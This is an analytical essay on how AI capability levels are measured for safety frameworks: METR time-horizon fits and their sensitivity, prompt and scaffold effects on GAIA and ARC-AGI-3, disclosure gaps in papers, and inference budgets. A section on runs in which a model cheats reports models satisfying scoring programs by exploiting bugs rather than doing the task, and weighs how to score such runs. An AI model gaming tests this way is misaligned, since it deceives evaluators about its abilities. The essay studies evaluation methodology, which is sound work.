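On the original suite of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is 10.7 times the second. The bracketed term in the formula is 1/4 at 80%, so 4^(1/*β*) must equal 10.7, which makes *β* about 0.585. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a third, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%) over about 3.4 doublings.

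The same two parameters give a horizon for any other bar:

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The first and last rows come mostly from the formula, because the suite had no tasks near 52 hours long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

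The 80% horizon also depends partly on how a model does on tasks it usually fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limitations that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model improves only on long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve gets flatter and its 80% horizon can fall. A framework with a cut-off at 80% success could then move a model down a level because the model had become more capable. This effect may partly explain Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as older models managed.

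### A new suite and a corrected fit

The January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, some because they were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, and the table shows seven of them:

| Model | Original suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
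| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With a cut-off of three hours, GPT-5 would have gone up a level five months after its release, even though the model hadn't changed. METR also switched to a different harness at the same time, but it attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

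The larger suite made the estimates more precise. The top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the intervals don't account for error in human completion times, which METR had measured for only five of the 31 long tasks.

METR made a second revision in March to correct a mistake in the fit. Its software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. This matters most for strong models because they succeed on most of the tasks, so the data fix the upper part of the curve and the slope determines the task length at which it falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 4^(1/0.6), or about 10 hours, if the slope is 0.6, and 16 hours if the slope is 0.5.

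In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 hours 30 minutes. After the correction, the estimate from the same attempts was 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower. A framework with a 12-hour cut-off would have had to move the model down a level because the new estimate was one minute too short. The penalty had also tended to lower 80% horizons, so the original 80% estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 was probably too low.

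### One model, many horizons

More than one estimate was still defensible after the mistake was removed. In a research note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried other reasonable analyses and reported the results for Opus 4.6 in the most detail, because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite.

One problem is the shape of the fitted curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than its actual record. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. If a capability level required a 50% horizon of at least 10 hours, a model could therefore drop below that level by becoming more reliable on short tasks.

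METR also fitted one slope to all the models instead of a separate slope to each. This version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the alternatives. With the shared slope, METR's published figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. The better predictions make the standard fit hard to prefer on statistical grounds, but they cover the whole suite and don't prove that the shared-slope curve is more accurate at 8 or 12 hours, where there are few tasks.

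The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and a cautious evaluator might leave those tasks out in case the model had seen them in training. Leaving them out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changed most other models' by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

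Errors in the human times cause a further bias. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of this bias, METR added noise to the times, observed how the horizon changed and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The adjustment reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

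| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| February estimate, with the penalty | about 14 hours 30 minutes |
| Penalty removed | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The highest estimate is 2.7 times the lowest. All six are still inside METR's confidence interval, which *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports as 5 to 66 hours. METR therefore regards the selection of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. That is a fair defence of the interval, but it doesn't protect a framework that acts on the central estimate. Most of the alternatives also fall below the published figure, so the differences don't cancel out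 as random errors would.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope fit. The flat stretch is a bad place for a framework's cut-off, because a small error in a model's measured ability becomes a large error in its horizon. A level that began at 10 minutes would be unstable even with plenty of tasks.

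### Runs in which a model cheats

A model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting an error in the program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs where this may have happened. Human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

The decision matters most on long tasks, where there are few results to offset it. Take a model that solves 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, again with invented numbers, it does the work properly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Drawing the curve through the results at one hour and 16 hours gives three different horizons:

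| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 8.5 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Counts as success | 60% | about 50 hours |

The estimated time horizon varies almost sixfold because a fifth of the runs at one task length are in dispute. Even if reviewers agreed about every run, they could still place the model at different capability levels.

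None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure assumes the model could not have done the work, which nobody has tested. Leaving it out assumes the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the others. An evaluator worried about missed capabilities could repeat the disputed runs with the loophole closed. When that isn't possible, the first and third rules give a range, and the level is secure if both ends are on the same side of the cut-off.

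### A steadier trend

METR's original analysis found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Errors in the level of the horizon have much less effect on this growth rate. If every estimate of how long humans take were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable:

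- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's averages use only the people who succeeded, so they omit those who might have needed much longer.
- A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With an error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a measured horizon of 16 hours could correspond to anything from 7 to 37 hours. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Someone forecasting when AI will reach a certain level may be able to tolerate that error, but an evaluator grading a particular model today can't use the trend to correct the grade.

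ErnestScribbler, whose code is public but almost entirely written by AI, identified one bias that could not be tested with the available data. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the measured doubling time would be too long. The effect would have to be large to matter much. From one minute to eight hours is 8.9 doublings. If the times were correct at the short end but half their true length at the long end, with the error growing steadily in between, the true range would be 9.9 doublings, and the true doubling time would be only about 10% shorter than the measured one.

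Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the treatment of human times. With the January suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped by 21%, from 165 days to 131. The treatment of human times changed it by less than 10%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the January data. The curves matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts diverged strongly.

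### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's suite had too few tasks that were hard enough for the strongest models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so there was very little data to fit the curve for the longest tasks.

METR responded on 20 November with a larger study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people much longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying MIT Technology Review). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers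 judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Horizons continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a horizon of about one working week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal does not give the success rate. Adding longer tasks should make the right-hand end of the curve depend less on its assumed shape. It may also increase reliance on estimated human times, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive.

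### What a 16-hour cut-off would mean

A framework that required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least 16 hours would have to specify the success rate. With a slope of 0.6, about what METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6, a model that reached 16 hours at 50% success would reach only 1.6 hours at 80%. To reach 16 hours at 80%, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 161 hours. If horizons double every four months, models would reach 16 hours at 80% about 13 months after they reached 16 hours at 50%.

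The framework would also need a guard band to allow for measurement error. METR says the choice of tasks often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If this is a 95% interval, a margin of 1.645 standard errors is a factor of about 1.8, which lowers the cut-off from 16 hours to about 9. The margin has to be a ratio because the errors are proportional to the horizon. At the same rate of doubling, the margin would bring the safeguards forward by a little over three months, a small drawback if a missed capability could cause serious harm.

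Even with the guard band, the level of Opus 4.6 would depend on the analysis. The model passes the 9-hour mark with METR's corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, but not with the shared slope, the private tasks or the noise adjustment. A framework would have to specify the suite, the curve, the treatment of cheating and the number of hours in advance. Astra would be easier to place, because if its 50% horizon is one 40-hour week, dividing by 2.3 leaves about 17 hours, still just above the unadjusted cut-off.

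A 16-hour horizon would mean a success rate of about 50% overall on tasks of that length, but the rate could be much higher or lower for a particular kind of job or a single task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an overall rate of 50% could therefore succeed every time at the tasks that matter for a particular danger. A general suite of software tasks can't establish which dangerous activities become possible at a 16-hour horizon.

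### Objections to the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. METR listed these features itself and accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It interprets the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and warns that an experienced employee would be faster.

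METR also looked outside its own suite and found roughly similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different absolute horizons. A reply in the comments at Transformer, which published Witkin's article, argues that these comparisons share the same weaknesses: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and developers train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. These shared weaknesses reduce the support that the comparisons give to the trend. The comparisons don't support the absolute horizons measured on METR's suite, since METR's own results show that horizons differ widely between domains.

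In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus mainly objects to the 50% success bar, which he considers too low to show that a model is reliable. He notes that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at that bar, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects the same at higher success rates. Marcus's point is strong for an employer, but weaker for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

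Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's benchmark with work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured in human working time, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Accounting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

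Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for its own research tasks in March and October. Taking the middle of each band of task lengths on a logarithmic scale and drawing METR's curve through the two results gives these rough horizons:

| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
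|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the horizon itself is much shorter than METR's. The 80% horizon hardly rises, because the agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, so they are weak evidence by themselves. They do suggest how Naam and METR can both be describing real progress accurately. In these data, even the trend depends on the success rate the evaluator chooses.

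## Prompts, scaffolds and test harnesses

METR's re-analyses all used the same recorded attempts. Changing the prompt, scaffold or harness produces different attempts from the same weights, because the evaluator's software controls most of what a model reads and can do.

Wording matters because a model reads text as tokens, and a small edit can change how a sentence divides into them. Answer format matters because a scoring program may accept only one form of a correct answer, such as "12" but not "twelve". A model that solves 62% of the hacking exercises but gives one in twenty of its correct answers in the wrong form scores 58.9%, below the 60% cut-off. Tools let a model run a calculation or look up a fact instead of relying on what it learned in training. A model normally has no memory of earlier requests unless the harness sends its earlier work back. It can also read only a limited amount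 of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to delete or summarise old material, which is called context management.

### Wording and format

Researchers have known for years that small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work from 2022 showing that the order of the worked examples in a prompt could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often didn't suit another. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) lists later findings that reordering or relabelling multiple-choice answers, or paraphrasing the instructions, affects rankings.

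Most of the early studies used small models, so it was reasonable to hope that the problem would fade. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the most harmful change of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

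| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces and similar edits | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The larger models are less sensitive to stray punctuation, but typing errors still affect them. These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers scores less. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%. Each figure also comes from a single run, so the worst of several partly reflects chance. The models had to answer with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to these changes than it is in normal use. With step-by-step reasoning, Opus 4.5's average loss from the most damaging word-level changes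 fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption, because even one swap between two neighbours counts as an altered ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. The large changes in rank occurred in the middle of the table, where many models had nearly the same score. The prompt would therefore affect which models pass a cut-off set in that range, but not one set well away from it.

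Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger numbers in *The Wording Effect*. They used language models to write and check about 20 rewordings of each problem, then tested eight open-weight models on the rewordings. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but when a rewording split the question into several smaller ones, it replied that it didn't have enough information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

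The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that answered each of 20 rewordings correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model scoring 93.4% has only 6.6 points to gain. The size of the loss also depends on which language models write, check and grade the rewordings. When the researchers used different ones, the share of problems that models solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. They have not compared the language models' judgements with those of people.

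If each of the 200 exercises has its own slightly lucky or unlucky wording, the effects on the capability level partly cancel out. But a template that introduces every exercise can push all the results in the same direction, and adding exercises does not remove that error. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found an effect of this kind on HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. Switching to the best of several prompting methods raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Running the same template again would not have exposed the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting a ranking as protocol-sensitive if it reverses under reasonable test choices, and an evaluator could also report a capability level as protocol-sensitive if it changes under such choices.

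### Three scaffolds on GAIA

On tasks with many steps, the scaffold can matter much more than the prompt's wording. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and combining the information. Five models attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times each. Starace published the hypotheses and design before collecting the data.

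The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the same model takes three roles: it writes a plan, carries it out, and then judges whether the answer is good enough or needs more work. In the third, planner-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation. The Level 2 results were:

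| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

With a cut-off of 60%, Haiku is at the lower level with all three scaffolds, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 are at the higher level with all three. The scaffold changes the level of the other two models, Sonnet and Opus, which are at the lower level with ReAct and at the higher level with either of the other scaffolds. At Level 1, with the same cut-off, no model's level changes with the scaffold.

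These figures leave out runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, Opus's best score falls from 83.7% to 69.8% and its gap from 28 points to 14. Neither treatment is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures blames the model for a software error, but leaving them out may remove some of the harder questions, because the fault arose in runs long enough for the software to have deleted earlier web addresses. The number of models whose level depends on the scaffold varies with both the cut-off and this decision:

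| Cut-off at Level 2 | Faulty runs left out | Faulty runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (Haiku) | none |
| 60% | 2 (Sonnet, Opus) | 2 (Sonnet, Opus) |
| 70% | 3 (Sonnet, Opus, Gemini) | 1 (Gemini) |
| 80% | 3 (Opus, Gemini, GPT-5.5) | 2 (Gemini, GPT-5.5) |

Random error explains some of these crossings. GPT-5.5 passes the 80% cut-off only with planner-executor, but the 95% interval for planner-executor's advantage over ReAct runs from −2 to 13 points. The gap between the best and worst of three scores is never negative, so it will look like an effect even when the scaffolds are equally good. Opus's gain from planner-actor-rater is much too large to be chance, with an interval of 21 to 35 points if the faulty runs are excluded and 6 to 22 if they count as failures.

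The effect differs between models. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and at Level 1 the Anthropic models fit that prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the gap was largest for Opus. Opus may have had little room to improve on the easier questions, or a poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on harder questions. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, but the data give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

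The ranking of the models also changes with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater and Gemini with planner-executor. With planner-actor-rater, GPT-5.5 replaces Opus in first place if the faulty runs count as failures. Sonnet and Haiku come fourth and fifth every time. If a relative rule like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU used Gemini as the reference model, Opus would meet the cut-off only with planner-actor-rater, while GPT-5.5 would meet it with every scaffold except planner-executor. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) in which rankings stayed stable across 33 scaffolds although absolute scores did not. That study covered more than 70 model configurations, which probably differed more in ability than the top three models here.

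ReAct's lower scores may partly reflect its tools, because it had a full web browser while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Those two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they organise the work. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-executor, and the other three models showed no clear difference, so neither scaffold was best for every model. Switching between the two changes no model's level at a 60% cut-off, but it changes the levels of Gemini and GPT-5.5 at 80%.

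All five models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores are not the best the models could achieve. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, and some models may have seen them in training. That would be more likely to distort the comparison between models than between scaffolds.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then win. The score compares the number of actions that the model needs with the number that people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

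| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, switching harnesses changes Astra's score by 36 points. With a cut-off of 60%, Astra reaches the higher level at every setting on the Provider Adapter, but only at the maximum on the Standard harness. The reasoning setting also matters more on the Standard harness, where scores range over 45 points, than on the Provider Adapter, where they range over about 3.

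Before choosing an action, Astra writes private reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. With the Standard harness, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, but gives Astra no information about the games. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the old material with a shorter version, a process called compaction, so that the model can continue.

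OpenAI had described the same problem five weeks before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out each game again after every action. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its main finding.

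ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter uses features that a company designed for its own models, so those features could account for a difference between two companies' scores. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels.

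Harness labels help only if people keep them when they quote scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had done the same in its own launch coverage. Comparing the two figures suggests a gain of 92 points between the models, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55 points, which is still very large.

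### Is the level about the model or the system?

ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that software affects scores but disagree about which software gives the more useful score. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings in its products, because those match real use and because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that differences in scores come from the models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its position, since it sells the features it recommends and its scores rise when evaluators use them.

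Neither score measures a model alone, because some software has to pass the model's moves to the game and return the result. "The model alone" therefore means the model with minimal software that every competitor shares. Shared software can still favour some models. If one company trains its model to rely on earlier reasoning and another trains its model to write good notes, a harness that keeps only notes will favour the second model.

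Software that lets a model use its own abilities also differs from software that does part of the task. A harness containing the rules of each game would make the score a poor measure of whether the model can discover rules. Returning the model's own reasoning does not have this effect, so most of the 99.9% is fairly Astra's achievement. A third harness in ARC Prize's report, PRO-LONG, gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although Astra wrote some of the tools itself. The same distinction applies to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which a software vendor claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the figures come from comparable games and the harness contains no help with particular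 puzzles, Opus 5 gained even more from better software than Astra did, but this needs an independent test.

A common harness is better for comparing models. A rule that compares each new model with a reference model also needs a common harness, because otherwise a company could pass or avoid the cut-off by changing its software. A common harness may still suit some models better than others, as the GAIA rankings show, so an evaluator should repeat the test with at least one alternative. If the new model scores higher than the reference model with one scaffold and lower with another, the test does not establish which is more capable.

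A capability level used to judge risk should describe the model with the best software that a relevant attacker could realistically use. Someone who misuses Astra through OpenAI's service can keep its reasoning and compact long conversations, just as a legitimate customer can. An evaluator who tested a dangerous skill only on a minimal harness could therefore miss a capability that attackers already had. The evaluator doesn't need to match every possible harness. Results from a harness that a specialist team would need a year to build are weak evidence of what a novice can do next month, though they may matter for a threshold about well-funded states.

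It therefore makes sense to take the best result from several scaffolds, but doing so biases the result upward. Suppose a model's true success rate is 58% with each of three scaffolds, and an evaluator tests each scaffold on a separate set of 200 exercises. Each score has about a 31% chance of reaching the 60% cut-off by luck, and the chance that at least one does is about 67%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of exercises and then testing the model with that scaffold on a fresh set.

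A framework could use both kinds of score if it stated which one each decision required. For Astra, a rule about progress at the frontier might use the 62.7% score, while a rule about what users can do with the model would use the Provider Adapter result. A cut-off of 80% with no harness specified would not give Astra a definite level.

### What published papers disclose

Someone reading a score needs to know how the evaluator obtained it, and academic papers rarely give enough detail. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They could obtain machine-readable full text for 4,766 of them, and a language model extracted the details. The rates below are for these full texts. Those for individual settings and for all settings together count only papers to which they applied:

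| What the paper discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether a reasoning model had reasoning switched on | 21.2% |
| The date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether a model that could use tools had any | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Abstracts are even less informative. Only 2.2% of abstracts about reasoning models mentioned whether reasoning was on, although more than half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in the part of 2026 that the audit covers. These rates describe academic work in applied fields, and AI developers and specialist evaluators may report their methods more fully.

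The papers also tend to test old models. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this estimate usually assumes that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a testing date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The assumption may explain part of the larger gap, or papers that give testing dates may also use newer models.

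Several weak settings can together make a model score far below its ability. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, 63% remains, so a score of 80% becomes about 50%. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine downgrades that lowers a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps are estimates from related comparisons, and the three measured ones also change the model, so the chain doesn't measure how much poor elicitation lowers any single model's score. In practice, one good setting may also make up for a bad one.

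One proposed 13-item checklist includes the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode, the tools, the scaffold and the prompt. Without those details, a high score is more useful than a low one to someone assigning a capability level. If the tasks were sound and new to the model, a high score shows that the model could do them with whatever software the researchers used, but a low score may only mean that the researchers used the wrong harness.

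## How much compute and effort a test allows

Some of the difference in scores between harnesses comes from how long the evaluator lets a model work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that most of the gap between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, disappeared when the models had more time. Evaluators limit time, tokens or spending because long runs are expensive, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing fails the task. Evaluators also decide how many answers a model may submit and whether it learns that an answer was wrong.

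### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these limits matter. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training, and the study measures it in tokens. The researchers, all at AISI, ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026), on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models.

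On the five main benchmarks, each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, compaction replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the software stopped it if it kept giving essentially the same one. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it received only an acknowledgement. On pass-or-fail tasks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

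The table gives average gains in percentage points. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, and HealthBench grades answers to medical questions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmission | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | mostly the newer ones |
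| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | some |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | none |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | all ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | three of five |

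Later answers also use tokens, so the two gains overlap and can't be added together. Every attempt used compaction, so the study did not measure compaction's separate contribution. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting point, which the study sets at the top of the range that published tests allow, about 1 to 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator with a budget near the bottom of the usual range would miss much more of the gain than the table suggests.

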